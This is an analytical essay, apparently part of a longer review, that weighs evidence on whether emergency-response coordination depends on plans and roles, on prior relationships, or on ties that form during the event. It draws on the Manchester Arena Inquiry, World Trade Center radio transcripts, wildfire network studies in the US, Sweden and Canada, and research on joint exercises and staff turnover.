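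The sample is also self-selected, and staff who found the exercises pointless may have been less likely to reply. All the evidence is self-reported. Nobody compared, for example, how quickly patients reached surgery with teams that had exercised and with teams that had not. Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response, but a survey of opinions cannot provide that. Three of the five authors worked in Public Health England's emergency response department when the exercises took place, though not on the teams that ran them.

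The best support for their conclusion comes from outside the study. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), severely criticised much of the response but accepted that the draft plan had worked well. It sent casualties to the hospitals best equipped to treat their injuries, where staff were waiting for them. He was concerned about how long the casualties had taken to get there.

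### The emergency services at the Arena

According to exercise guidance in evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), people who have exercised together and know each other respond much more effectively than people who first meet in a disaster. Greater Manchester's police, fire and ambulance services had exercised together a year before the Manchester Arena bombing, in Exercise Winchester Accord, which took place at the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre, in May 2016. The Independent described the scenario as a marauding attack by suicide bombers and gunmen.

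The exercise went badly. Firefighters reached the simulated bombing 90 minutes late, according to The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*. A fire station manager later told the Inquiry that the fire and ambulance services had both been expecting a call from the police, as Counter Terror Business' *Manchester terrorism training exercise 'quite a disaster'* reported. Much of the trouble involved the force duty officer, the police inspector who leads the first stage of the response to an attack. Saunders found that the duty officer in the exercise had been overwhelmed, particularly early on, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'*.

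The national police inspectorate also warned that November that the force relied too heavily on the duty officer, who had so many tasks that some would probably not get done. An inspector told the hearings that the police plan for a marauding attack was detailed on tactics but not on working with other agencies, according to The Independent's *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry*.

Six months later the response failed in much the same way. It started well, with armed police quickly establishing that there were no gunmen in the City Room, the foyer where the bomb had exploded. The police commander there correctly judged it safe enough for rescuers without special protection, but nobody asked him. Within 26 minutes of the explosion the duty officer was struggling with his different roles, and he was hard to reach by phone.

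Only one paramedic was in the foyer during the first 44 minutes, and only three ever entered it. The first fire engine took more than two hours to arrive. Police officers, Arena staff and members of the public had no stretchers, so they carried the injured out on advertising hoardings, crowd barriers and tables. Saunders concluded that one of the dead, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the response had been better, and that there was a remote possibility of saving another, Saffie-Rose Roussos. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry* describes the service's performance as "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective".

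Britain's emergency services already had shared rules for this situation, the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles. These require commanders to meet in one place, or at least stay in contact, and to pool what they know about the risks. In Manchester the commanders did neither. The services had also written their own plans, but some responders didn't know them, others misunderstood them, and some who understood them failed to carry them out. During the hearings Saunders suggested abandoning the joint principles, but he changed his mind because the witnesses all thought that following them was still the best way to help the injured.

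The Manchester case counts against relying on joint exercises alone. Winchester Accord brought the services together for a similar attack in the same city, and it showed that the duty officer had too much to do, one of the faults that mattered most a year later. An exercise can reveal that problem, but someone then has to reassign part of the work. The Inquiry found that debriefs had often failed to identify what needed to change, and that the services had not always corrected the shortcomings they did identify. Greater Manchester Police accepted in its *Statement in response to Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume Two Report* (2022) that it had not acted on the lessons of earlier exercises.

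The case also counts against relying on written doctrine, but a defender of the plans-and-roles view can reply that the services hadn't practised the doctrine properly. Saunders largely agreed, saying that the principles had not become part of responders' "muscle memory" and calling for more practice, "and the right sort of practice". This may well be correct, but if defenders blame every failure on too little practice, no failure can count against their view. The view would be more convincing if they could say beforehand which practised plans will work.

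The hospitals had found that their plan worked and had two months to fix the details, while the police had seen theirs fail and left the main fault in place for a year. The distribution plan also settled the important question in advance, so the hospitals could do their part with very little discussion. The joint principles required commanders to confer during the emergency, when they were very unsure whether gunmen were present. It's plausible that practice is enough for the first kind of plan, and that people are more likely to follow the second kind if they know the people they are supposed to talk to. One night in one city can't establish this, especially since the hospital staff were working in familiar and fairly safe buildings.

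Knowing each other better might have helped the commanders, depending on whom they knew. A fire officer who knew only the duty officer would still have had trouble getting through to him, but one who also knew the police commander in the foyer could have rung the commander and learned that it was safe to come. Most members of the other services didn't notice that the firefighters were missing, which suggested to Saunders that they didn't appreciate what firefighters could contribute. Meeting some firefighters might have taught them this, but so might a good briefing. A proper test of the relationships view would require knowing who on duty that night had taken part in Winchester Accord and whom they had met there.

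The duty officer's own account suggests another difficulty, which is that knowing what strangers will do can be a reason to withhold information from them. He had declared Operation Plato, the police code name for a marauding attack, but had not told the fire and ambulance services. He said this was deliberate, because he feared that they would then keep their staff out of the foyer. Saunders found instead that he had too much to do. If the officer's account is right, he withheld the information because he expected the other services to follow procedure.

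### Whether command systems depend on acquaintance

Supporters of the relationships view reply more generally that command systems work best among people who already know each other. They usually cite a 2006 paper by Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, who examined how American urban search and rescue teams had used the Incident Command System in nine disasters. They concluded that it works best when its users belong to the same community, when the tasks are routine for them, and when few improvised groups are involved. If so, the system is least reliable in the large, unfamiliar emergencies that are supposed to be the best argument for it. But people in the same community have usually trained together too, so their training could also explain why the system works better among them.

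Nowell and colleagues cite similar findings by Donald Moynihan, a public administration researcher. Moynihan found that trust and earlier working relationships strongly influenced how responses under the Incident Command System worked, and that the system often had difficulty absorbing new members as a response grew. The second finding is a problem for the plans-and-roles view, because standard roles are meant to help a response absorb newcomers.

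For their own study, the researchers gave 25 wildfire commanders and deputy commanders a grid of the posts and agencies that matter in a large fire in April 2012. The commanders marked who should be in active communication with whom for the response to be effective. The researchers kept a tie only if at least 75% of the commanders had marked it, and they checked the result with the commanders the following year.

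The network contained only 14% of the possible ties. Ten posts formed a closely connected core, eight of them in the visiting team and two in the local National Forest. Around the core were looser groups for fire operations, emergency services, local government and public information. These groups dealt with the core mostly through a few intermediaries, such as the county sheriff. The members of the outer groups also had some direct ties to each other, which might keep information moving if the core broke down. Network researchers call this pattern a core–periphery structure, and the commanders' version fitted it moderately well (a correlation of 0.56 with the pure form). The commanders couldn't agree on any ties for several responders.

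The study by Nowell and colleagues gives some support to the plans-and-roles view. If most pairs of responders can do without direct contact, the size of a disaster is less of an obstacle than the number of possible pairs suggests. The commanders could also describe the network entirely by role, since the grid listed "sheriff" without naming a county. But the study reports what commanders think a good network looks like, and doesn't compare the results of real responses. The 75% rule also makes the network look sparser, because it excludes a tie that 18 of the 25 commanders considered essential. Nowell and colleagues acknowledge that county emergency managers might have drawn a different network.

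The network also depends heavily on its bridging actors, and in their work prior acquaintance may be hard to replace. The visiting team's liaison officer is usually an outsider with few local contacts and no command over evacuations or road closures. Nowell and colleagues therefore offer the untested hypothesis that an outside team manages a response better when local people belong to the core. Because the country has so few top-level teams, most sheriffs can't expect to have met the visiting commander before the fire. They are much more likely to know the local forest supervisor, who can introduce them.

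## Whether responders turn to people they already knew

A forest supervisor can introduce the sheriff to the visiting commander only if the fire is in the forest they manage. Supporters of the emergent-network view think the same problem arises in emergencies generally, because nobody knows in advance which organisations will be involved.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth. In a 2014 paper, the management researchers Tammy Beck and Donde Plowman used the response as a case of organisations working together temporarily in circumstances nobody had expected. It's hard to think of an exercise that would have introduced the right people to each other. But such an unusual event illustrates the view without testing it well, because most emergencies are floods, fires and crashes, and the agencies that respond to them can guess who some of their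 partners will be.

*Emergent Coordinators in the World Trade Center Disaster* (Petrescu-Prahova and Butts, 2008) summarises Russell Dynes's classification of the organisations that respond to disasters. A police force does its usual work with its usual structure. A relief charity does its usual work but takes on many new volunteers. A private firm may keep its structure but do something new, such as lending staff and equipment for disaster relief. Other groups form only because of the disaster, so no exercise could have included them, and the charity's new volunteers will have missed any exercise held before they joined.

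Even responders who could have met beforehand don't necessarily follow the plan on whom to contact. In a 2006 study of local emergency management, cited in *Patterns of preference and practice* by Faas, Velez and colleagues, Choi and Brower found large differences between the official point of contact for each emergency function and the people responders expected to approach. This finding fits poorly with the plans-and-roles view, whereas supporters of the relationships view would expect people to ignore the contact list and call someone they know.

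A response network can be called "emergent" because it differs from the plan or because it connects strangers. Only connections between strangers count against the view that responders turn to people they already knew. In a laboratory simulation that Thomas Drabek and Eugene Haas published in 1969, a police team had to deal with a disaster. Sergeants, who normally played little part in handling cases, became central to the team and began collecting information and passing it on. The pattern of communication changed, but the sergeants were presumably still talking to their own colleagues.

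### Radio traffic at the World Trade Center

Transcripts of radio traffic in New York on 11 September 2001 give an unusually detailed record of a response network forming. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which managed the World Trade Center as well as airports, tunnels and a railway, released these transcripts of its own channels after the New York Times sued. Petrescu-Prahova and Butts analysed 17 channels over periods of up to three and a half hours, starting just after the first plane struck at 8:46 a.m. Police and security staff used nine of the channels, and people with no special emergency training, such as electricians, lift staff and airport managers, used the other eight.

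The researchers worked out who had spoken to whom and then looked for coordinators. To count as one, a person had to be in the top tenth of the channel on two measures: how many people they communicated with, and how often they lay on the shortest route between two others. The researchers inferred formal roles from names and call signs, so anyone addressed as a "desk", "dispatcher" or "command" counted as having the job of coordinating. Adding up all the channels gives these figures:

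| | Became coordinators | Did not | Share who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a formal coordinating role | 24 | 73 | 24.7% |
| Had no such role | 161 | 1,724 | 8.5% |

Of the 185 coordinators, 161 (87%) had no formal coordinating role, because people with such a role made up only 5% of the people on the radio. They were almost three times as likely as others to become coordinators, but three-quarters of them did little coordinating. Petrescu-Prahova and Butts had expected trained responders to rely more on formal roles than the electricians did, but found no clear difference. They concluded that planners can't reliably predict who will become central in the first hours, and that it may be unwise to reserve communication resources for people with coordinating job titles.

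The transcripts are much less informative about strangers. Each channel belonged to one group of staff, many of whom must have known each other. In one exchange, operations staff called John, Jerry and Frank, who had evidently met before, agree on a street corner where everyone should gather, and then have to choose another place when the first becomes unusable. An electrician who became a hub that morning may have been the person everyone rang on a normal day too, but the researchers had no record of who usually talked to whom.

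Renshaw, Livas and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Complex Interactions in a Disrupted Environment*, used the same transcripts to study why a few people had so much of the traffic. For each channel, they built a statistical model that predicted the next call from the earlier ones, then simulated the channel with one influence at a time switched off. Removing ordinary turn-taking habits, such as answering whoever has just called, reduced the concentration of traffic on a few people by more than 70% on average. Removing the influence of formal roles reduced it by 30% to 40%, and removing the tendency to call people who had already been active reduced it by about 30%.

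Someone drawn into a conversation early on by chance may have become a hub largely because one call led to another. This is better evidence for the emergent-network view than the 87% figure, since it describes how a network can grow out of the event itself. But the model couldn't include friendships because nobody had recorded them. If people preferred to call their friends and the friends called back, some of the apparent effect of turn-taking might have been due to friendship.

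### Expected and actual go-betweens in 21 wildfires

Faas and colleagues studied bridging actors, the people or agencies that connect groups which would otherwise have no contact. Before the 2013 fire season, they asked local leaders in four north-western states to imagine that an outside team had arrived to manage a large fire and wanted one person to explain local conditions, contacts, priorities, culture and politics. They asked the leaders whom they would trust to do this.

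After the season, the researchers surveyed people who had responded to 21 large fires. They asked which local individuals had helped the respondent to work with the visiting team, and which had taken the lead in keeping the various agencies in touch. For the 19 counties that took part in both surveys, the answers were as follows:

| | Expected link to the team (before) | Actual link to the team (during) | Actual link between agencies (during) |
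|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 244 | 117 | 79 |
| Chose their own type of agency | 45% | 3% | 7% |
| Went to the fire service | 40% | under 10% | 13% |
| Went to federal land agencies | 13% | 34% | 33% |
| Went to the visiting team itself | not asked | 34% | 20% |

Federal land agencies such as the Forest Service became the most common link to the visiting team, although few local leaders had expected this. In a third of the answers about working with the team, respondents named one of its own members, so they were dealing with it directly. In about half of the remaining answers, they named someone from a federal land agency.

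Faas and colleagues offer several reasons for the change. Wildfires often start in the forest, so the Forest Service is involved first. Fire departments are busy protecting houses and may have no time to act as go-betweens. People in the rural Northwest often distrust the federal government, which may have kept them from naming its staff when the fire was hypothetical. Preferences can also conflict. If the county wants to deal with the team through the sheriff and the town wants to go through the fire chief, at least one may not get its choice.

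The two surveys behind the fall from 45% to 3% used different questions. Before the season, people chose someone to explain their community to outsiders. Afterwards, they named someone who had helped them understand the outsiders. A fire chief could choose another firefighter to speak for the community and still learn more about the visiting team from the Forest Service, which often hires such teams.

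The mix of respondents changed too. Town governments made 69 of the 244 nominations before the season but only 3 of the 117 about links to the team afterwards. They had been among the most likely to nominate people from their own kind of organisation. The change in respondents can't explain the whole drop, because the fire service, which had also tended to nominate its own, made a large share of the nominations both times (42% and 34%). Few individuals answered both surveys, so the researchers couldn't check whether anyone had changed their mind.

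The type of agency is also a poor guide to who knows whom. A fire chief in a small county may have known the local forest ranger for 20 years, but if he turns to her during a fire, in these figures he is counted only as someone who went outside the fire service. Two members of the team, Nowell and Steelman, had found that personal acquaintance predicted who communicated in three earlier wildfires better than shared roles or affiliations did. In the survey before the 2013 season, 130 of the 244 nominations gave a person's name as well as a job. Checking how many of the people named became go-betweens would have been a more direct test of the relationships view.

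Faas and colleagues nevertheless recommend tabletop exercises and drills, reasoning that people are more likely to approach someone they have met. They did not study exercises, so this is their opinion. Their data are more useful for deciding whom to invite. If local fire departments expect to link the community with the visiting team but the Forest Service usually does it, an exercise for the fire departments alone will introduce the wrong people.

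### Old and new ties in Sweden and Canada

A more direct test is to record, for each pair of responders, whether they had worked together before the emergency and whether they did so during it. Researchers did this for the wildfires in Västmanland, Sweden, in 2014 and at Fort McMurray, Alberta, in 2016, both unprecedented by their countries' standards. The Swedish respondents belonged to a headquarters that officials had improvised a few days into the fire. The Canadians worked in the provincial operations centre in Edmonton, which is open around the clock and brings in staff from every ministry for an emergency of this size. After the fires, respondents marked on a list which of the others they had worked with before the fire and which they had worked with during it.

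| Average per responder | Västmanland | Fort McMurray |
|---|---|---|
| Ties before the fire | 6.9 | 13.7 |
| Ties in use during the fire | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| – of which pre-existing | 3.8 (54%) | 7.9 (82%) |
| – of which new | 3.2 (46%) | 1.7 (18%) |
| Share of pre-existing ties that went unused | 46% | 43% |

Most of the working ties in both fires were pre-existing, as supporters of the relationships view would expect, but almost half of those in Sweden were new. Responders also used only 57% of their earlier ties in Canada and 54% in Sweden. These rates were similar, so pre-existing ties made up a larger share of the Canadian network mainly because the Canadians had started with twice as many as the Swedes.

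Whether acquaintance made a difference depends on how often strangers worked together, and so on how many strangers there were. In a Swedish network of 50 people, the average responder would have known about 7 of the other 49, leaving about 42 strangers. Since he or she formed 3.2 new ties, each stranger would have had a chance of about 8%, compared with 54% for each acquaintance. The same calculation for three possible sizes gives:

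| People in the network | Chance for a stranger, Sweden (acquaintance: 54%) | Chance for a stranger, Canada (acquaintance: 57%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15% | 11% |
| 50 | 8% | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2% |

Responders would have been as likely to work closely with a stranger as with an acquaintance only if the network had about 14 people in Sweden or 18 in Canada. In networks that small, almost every pair would have had to be old acquaintances or new partners. A centre that brings in every provincial ministry was presumably much larger. So responders were almost certainly more likely to work closely with people they already knew, probably several times more likely.

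These figures may understate how many earlier ties responders used. The researchers counted any earlier collaboration, however slight, as a tie, but they counted a tie as used only if a respondent reported "much" collaboration during the fire. Memory could distort the figures in the other direction, because people who have just been through a major fire together may more easily remember having worked together before.

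The list also included only people who had joined the response. If a Swedish official knew 40 people in other agencies and 10 of them came to the headquarters, the survey would record those 10 relationships and miss the other 30, though she may have put just as much effort into those. The share of all her relationships that proved useful would be far lower than 54%.

However, acquaintance also influenced who came. The Swedish organisers spent considerable time looking for staff and found some through personal networks. Many other people, most of whom had personal connections to the county's staff, rang up and offered to help. In an improvised headquarters, people often first use their relationships to bring others in. A comparison among those who were present will miss this effect, which may have been one of the more important ones.

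### Why responders used some ties and not others

The researchers looked for patterns in these choices using an exponential random graph model, which resembles a regression, but the outcome it explains is the network itself. Two people with a shared contact may work together more often than they would if responders had formed the same number of ties at random. The model estimates the strength of that tendency while allowing for others, such as a preference for people in leading roles. The researchers fitted one model to pairs without an earlier tie, to explain which of them began working together, and another to pairs with an earlier tie, to explain which of them worked together again.

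In both countries, responders were more likely to use an earlier tie if the two people had a third contact in common. In the invented flood, Ana, Ben and Chloe all knew each other, while Dev and Ellen knew only one another, so Ana and Ben would be more likely to use their tie than Dev and Ellen. One possible explanation is that Chloe can vouch for both Ana and Ben, and either of them would be embarrassed to let the other down in front of her. Another is that all three have related jobs and the flood required those jobs.

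If the pattern holds more widely, how an exercise brings people together affects whether responders later use the ties it creates. A one-day event for one person from each of 30 agencies may create many isolated ties like Dev and Ellen's. A smaller group that keeps meeting is likely to create ties with shared contacts, which responders in these two fires were more likely to use. Nobody has tested this, and the smaller group would leave out more of the agencies that might be needed.

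New ties, by contrast, went mainly to people who were already well connected and to people in designated leading roles. This fits the plans-and-roles view quite well, because people who need help and don't know anyone look for the person in charge, and swift trust may be enough to get them started. In Sweden, responders also favoured strangers who came from their own organisation or who spent a similar amount of their working week on crisis management. The researchers suggest that people in the improvised headquarters knew too little about each other to choose more freely. They couldn't get their model of new ties to work when it included shared contacts, although a weaker check suggested that shared contacts mattered for new ties too.

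People in leading roles were no more likely than others to turn to a given person they already knew, but they knew more people. Canadians who spent over 16 hours a week on crisis management were less likely to turn to a given person they knew, probably because they knew so many.

There also seems to be a limit on how many close partners a responder can use. The Canadians had almost seven more earlier ties than the Swedes but only 2.6 more working ties. On average, respondents in both countries rated their success at contacting the people they needed as better than "well", so few seem to have been cut off for lack of acquaintances. Having more acquaintances may mainly save responders from having to find and assess strangers, which could still be valuable in the first few hours, when they have no time to do so.

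### Coffee in Alberta and a forum in Sweden

The emergency manager in Alberta who told the researchers about the "speed of trust" described going to events held by companies and charities and inviting them back. The manager thought this made a real difference in an emergency, even if it looked to an observer like only coffee and gossip. The manager also thought that having coffee with somebody once, or even knowing them by reputation, could be enough.

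Västmanland's municipalities, government agencies and other bodies had a regional forum, called USAM, which met four times a year to discuss collaboration. The forum did not convene when the fire came, and its members had not been sure what it was supposed to do in an emergency. One local official recalled that people found themselves among crowds of strangers from other parts of the county. The county had also practised running a headquarters, but according to one official it lacked the staff to work on two fronts, and people were unclear about whom the headquarters was meant to serve.

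The forum may well have created good relationships, but nobody had arranged for its members to work in the same place during a fire. The 46% of ties that went unused do not include those of members who never came to the headquarters. In Alberta, a large emergency automatically brings the ministries into one centre, so officials who have had coffee together are quite likely to end up in the same room. The province relied on both acquaintance and a formal system, which made the acquaintances easier to use.

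Responders who can choose their contacts freely may not choose the people they most need. *Joining forces*, a summary of the wildfire research in The Conversation, says that responders tend to form relationships with supervisors, earlier contacts, members of their own organisation and friends of friends, who may not be the right collaborators when time is short. The article recommends building relationships among people whose tasks are connected. For example, people who plan evacuation routes need to know those who arrange the shelters where the routes end.

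*Choose your collaborators wisely* (2022), which covers wildfire responders in the same two countries, supports this advice. It reports that people were more effective when they collaborated with others working on the same task, but not when they simply had more collaborators. If an evacuation planner spent the day on the phone to a trusted friend in public relations, that would count in favour of the relationships view in any of these tables, even though the two work on different tasks.

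### Friends and preparedness partners

Friendship may not be enough to make organisations work together in an emergency. In *Understanding Multiplexity of Collaborative Emergency Management Networks*, Kapucu and Hu (2016) found that friendship encouraged the organisations they studied to join preparedness work, but it was the ties from that work that influenced which organisations collaborated in the response.

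On this account, the coffee in Alberta would help mostly by getting a company or charity to take part in planning. Two agencies that have never planned together would have less reason to work together in a flood, even if their directors are friends. This counts against the simplest version of the relationships view, that any friendly contact is enough, and against the idea that responders build their network from nothing in each emergency.

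The result can't show whether agencies cooperate in an emergency because of their relationships or their plans, since agencies that prepare together usually end up with both. They may also cooperate in both preparation and the emergency simply because the law makes them jointly responsible for evacuations.

Kapucu and Garayev (2013), in *Designing, Managing, And Sustaining Functionally Collaborative Emergency Management Networks*, also give a reason to keep friendship separate from other ties. In 118 survey responses from four metropolitan regions in Florida, they found that friendship and advice networks followed different patterns during preparedness and response. Friendships that exist before a hurricane are therefore not a reliable guide to who will ask whom for advice during one.

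### What the older ties can show about exercises

The evidence for the relationships view and the evidence for the emergent-network view conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different choices. An emergency strongly influences which agencies matter. In the Northwest, the Forest Service became the main link regardless of whom local leaders had said they would trust. Among the people present, responders prefer those they already know, at least in the two fires where researchers asked. They still form new ties when none of their acquaintances has the right job.

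The share of new ties will then depend largely on how many acquaintances are present. At the Swedish rates in a network of 50, slightly under half of a responder's working ties will be new if she knows 7 of the others, but about 70% if she knows only 3. Studies of very large disasters will therefore tend to find networks that formed during the response, and studies of standing operations centres to find old colleagues working together.

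Neither fire provides direct evidence about exercises, because the researchers did not separate the earlier ties by how they had formed. Many of the Canadian ties were probably between people who worked in the same building or ministry, and responders there were more likely to use an earlier tie within their own organisation. But the Alberta managers said they prepared and practised with their partners between emergencies, so some of the ties may have come from exercises.

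The survey may even have missed the relationships that exercises are most likely to create. It defined collaboration as regular professional contact for purposes such as exchanging information or planning together. A fire officer and a hospital manager who spent one day together at a full-scale exercise might not have counted this as regular contact. If they then worked together during the fire, they would have appeared to be strangers forming a new tie. Members of an exercise planning team meet repeatedly, so their contact would probably have counted as regular.

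Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the Swedish responders' earlier ties came from exercises, and that they used these as often as their other earlier ties. The average responder would have had about 1.4 ties from exercises and used about 0.7 of them, out of 7 working ties in all. Exercises would then account for roughly one in nine working ties. If half of the earlier ties came from exercises, they would account for more than one in four.

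## Whether exercises create relationships that last

Exercises can supply the ties that responders use in an emergency only if they create new ties, rather than just gather people who already have them. Suppose 30 people attend a tabletop exercise, and a survey that evening finds that 100 of the 435 possible pairs know each other well enough to ring for help. If 80 of those pairs already knew each other that well in the morning, the exercise created only 20 ties. A researcher who surveyed people only afterwards would credit it with all 100.

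The relationships in an exercise probably overlap heavily with existing ones, because organisers find it easiest to invite people they already deal with. Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises*, interviewed 23 managers who had run disaster exercises in Iran's health system. One said that organisers expect coordination with non-governmental organisations to be difficult, so they turn to accessible government bodies to hold the exercise sooner. Kapucu and Hu found that friendship also draws organisations into preparedness work.

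Some of the people most useful to know in an emergency may not attend exercises. A Swedish police officer who led exercises said that experienced officers swapped shifts at the last minute because they were afraid of appearing weak, that others took sick leave, and that younger colleagues became reluctant too. Exercises can still create relationships when these officers are absent, but fewer will be with the people who would take charge in an emergency.

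Surveying participants before and after an exercise doesn't isolate its effect, because colleagues also meet through ordinary work. Researchers would need to survey similar people who didn't attend as well, and survey both groups again a few years later to see whether the relationships lasted. Each of the studies below does only part of this.

### What participants think of each other afterwards

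In *The impacts of disaster exercises on participants*, Peterson and Perry (1999) studied professional firefighters and two exercises, one on hazardous materials and one on a medical emergency with mass casualties. They used a quasi-experimental design, meaning a planned comparison without random assignment to groups. They concluded that a successful exercise can improve firefighters' opinion of teamwork and of the response network's effectiveness.

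The firefighters' opinion of their equipment and training could improve as well. An exercise doesn't usually change the equipment, so part of the effect may have been the good mood after a successful day, which would raise most ratings. The firefighters may also have learned what the equipment could do. But the effect on their opinion of the planning was unclear, so mood probably doesn't explain everything. The finding is limited to exercises that go well. After one that went as badly as Winchester Accord in Manchester, participants might think less of the other services.

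Perry returned to the subject in a 2004 paper, *Disaster exercise outcomes for professional emergency personnel and citizen volunteers*. According to a summary by Carlström, Berlin and colleagues (2019) in *Collaboration Exercises in Emergency Work*, police officers had little confidence before the exercises in how the fire departments organised themselves, and ambulance staff had only a vague idea of how the police were managed. Both problems lessened afterwards, though Carlström and colleagues describe the overall benefit Perry found as rather limited.

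Perry's result concerns opinions about whole organisations. A police officer can come to respect the fire service without knowing any firefighters, so the result is better evidence that exercises strengthen swift trust than that they create personal ties. Respect for an organisation may have an advantage over personal ties, because it doesn't depend on any particular person staying in the job.

*Patterns of communication during full-scale emergency/disaster drills* comes closer to measuring ties. It is based on observations of a full-scale exercise in north central Texas in 2017 and later interviews with 14 experienced officials and first responders. The interviews covered whom they had communicated with while planning and running the exercise, and whom people had turned to when the standard channels were down. City fire departments and a university were the main bridging actors.

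The university may not be as central in a real emergency. The study cites a 2017 notice that the University of North Texas would join an exercise at Apogee Stadium, its own football ground. If this was the exercise studied, the university may have been central because it was the host, a role it would not have in a flood on the other side of the city. The interviews also took place only after the exercise, so they can't show which contacts were new.

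### Side by side in Sweden

In Sweden the police, rescue and ambulance services are legally equal. Officers can give orders only to their own staff, so cooperation at the scene has to be voluntary, and the services hold joint exercises partly to practise it. Between 2007 and 2012, two researchers spent 96 hours watching full-scale joint exercises, each with 50 to 300 participants, in three parts of the country. They also held 32 interviews with people from the three services.

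The researchers distinguished three ways of working together. Services can take turns, with one finishing before the next begins; work in parallel, each doing its own job beside the others; or work synchronously, overlapping their efforts and helping with each other's tasks. The exercises were supposed to practise synchronous work, the only kind that requires much conversation between, say, a police officer and a paramedic. The researchers saw it only briefly, for example when people were getting victims out of wrecked cars or a burning building. The rest of the time, the services took turns or worked in parallel.

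During an exercise about a fire on a car ferry, police officers came aboard and watched while too few ambulance staff treated and carried the injured. One officer later explained that the police weren't used to handling injured people and feared making the injuries worse. In a school fire exercise, many officers spent their time writing pretend victims' names and addresses on forms, which the organisers then threw away. In another exercise, a police officer struggled to carry a casualty while ambulance and rescue staff stood a few metres away, and a civilian observer came to help.

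Many people had to wait during exercises. In one exercise about a fire in a road tunnel, about a dozen people never got to take part and stood in small groups in a cold, windy car park, complaining that they felt useless. People can get to know each other by complaining together, but the researchers generally found that participants kept to colleagues from their own service.

The organisers had partly caused this. They made scenarios complicated in the hope that people would have to ask each other for help. One exercise at a nuclear power plant combined severe weather, technical breakdowns, a traffic accident, a building fire and a release of radioactivity. The complexity had the opposite effect, because people who were unsure what was going on stayed with their own colleagues and did familiar jobs that they could have practised without the other services. Firefighters carried casualties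 out of smoke-filled buildings, ambulance staff stabilised them, and the police stood at the cordon.

Participants also found it hard to work with people they didn't know. Supporters of the relationships view can fairly cite this as a reason for people to meet before a disaster. But it also suggests that a large full-scale exercise is a poor place for them to meet, because people seem to need to know each other a little before they will work together in one.

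Participants had little time to make up for this afterwards. They packed up, had some refreshments, heard a brief review and went home. In an exercise about arson at a naval base, ambulance staff refused to enter the underground caverns until the police had secured them, and the exercise leaders eventually had to order them in. The duty officer in Manchester later said he had feared this behaviour from the other services. After the exercise, the Swedish police held their review on their own, so the other services never learned why the police had made different decisions.

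The exercise leaders, by contrast, met again several weeks later to discuss the results. The Swedish exercises may therefore have created more lasting relationships among the few organisers than among the hundreds of participants, but the researchers did not record who knew whom.

### A redesigned exercise

Berlin and Carlström also studied a different design, called the three-level collaboration exercise. Its organisers build imbalances into the scenario so that people have to help with each other's tasks. For instance, the first ambulance might arrive with too few staff, so that police officers have to help carry the injured. Participants try different ways of cooperating to find one that works, and have time to discuss it in seminars.

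Carlström and colleagues compared this design with ordinary joint exercises in their review. It pooled questionnaires from 477 people who had taken part in full-scale exercises in Norway and Sweden, from traffic accidents to rescues at sea. People rated how much they had learned and how useful the exercise was for real emergencies, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last row of the table is a calculation from the other two, and it assumes that the overall average gives every participant equal weight:

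| | Participants | Learning | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exercises | 477 | 3.54 | 3.64 |
| Three-level exercises | 131 | 3.78 | 3.72 |
| Other exercises | 346 | 3.45 | 3.61 |

Participants rated the redesigned exercises about a third of a point higher on learning, a noticeable difference of roughly half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). The usefulness ratings were only about a tenth of a point higher, so participants felt they had learned more but hardly expected it to help them more in a real emergency.

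Even the difference in learning may not be due to the design. The three-level exercises involved three organisations each, while the exercises at sea involved between 8 and 27, and it's easier to work closely with two partners than with 26. Response rates ranged from 17% to 95%. The reviewers were also assessing their own work, since at least one of them was involved in every study they included.

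Most respondents said they had learned something new, especially about the other organisations, and thought the exercises were more valuable for commanders than for staff in the field. These answers don't show whether people had made contacts they would use later, because a participant could learn a lot about the coastguard by watching its staff all day without speaking to any of them.

### What recent research measures

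Recent research hasn't filled this gap. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of tabletop exercises for ambulance crews and others who treat mass casualties before they reach hospital. It includes 13 studies, selected from more than 2,400 records. Only four concerned exercises meant to improve coordination between agencies or across a whole system. The rest were about applying rules for sorting patients or making decisions within a clinical team.

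The reviewers classified the outcomes with the Kirkpatrick model. Ten studies covered participants' reactions and ten covered what they had learned, but only three covered results and two covered later behaviour, including the Manchester study by Skryabina and colleagues. The most common instruments were knowledge tests (eight studies) and satisfaction ratings (seven). Five studies measured confidence. None of these instruments measures whether participants got to know people in other emergency services.

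The follow-up periods were also too short to show whether relationships last. One study tested participants again after a week, which is reasonable for measuring how well they remembered rules about which patients to treat first. But the value of a relationship depends on whether it lasts until the next disaster, which may be years later. Another study followed hospitals' preparedness for two years, so longer follow-up is feasible. Its researchers could also have given staff a list of names and asked whom they knew, as Faas and colleagues did before the wildfire season.

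### How turnover removes ties

Even a tie that an exercise certainly created is of little use to an agency if one of the two people has left. Suppose that a fifth of post-holders leave each year and that each person's departure is independent of everyone else's. The chance that one person is still in post after a year is 0.8, so the chance that both members of a pair are is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. After *n* years it is 0.8 to the power of 2*n*, which gives 26% after three years. The same calculation for three possible rates gives:

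| Share of post-holders who leave each year | Pairs intact after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 53% | 35% |
| 20% | 64% | 26% | 11% |
| 30% | 49% | 12% | 3% |

These rates are assumed for illustration. At the middle rate, a hospital that holds a live exercise every three years would have lost about three-quarters of its pairs by the next one. The Manchester hospitals, which had held an exercise two months before the bombing, would have kept about 93% of theirs.

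A fire chief who stays in post for three years will find that about half of the people he met in the exercise are still there, since he loses a contact only when the other person leaves. He doesn't see the pairs in which both people have gone, so he may overestimate how much of the network survives.

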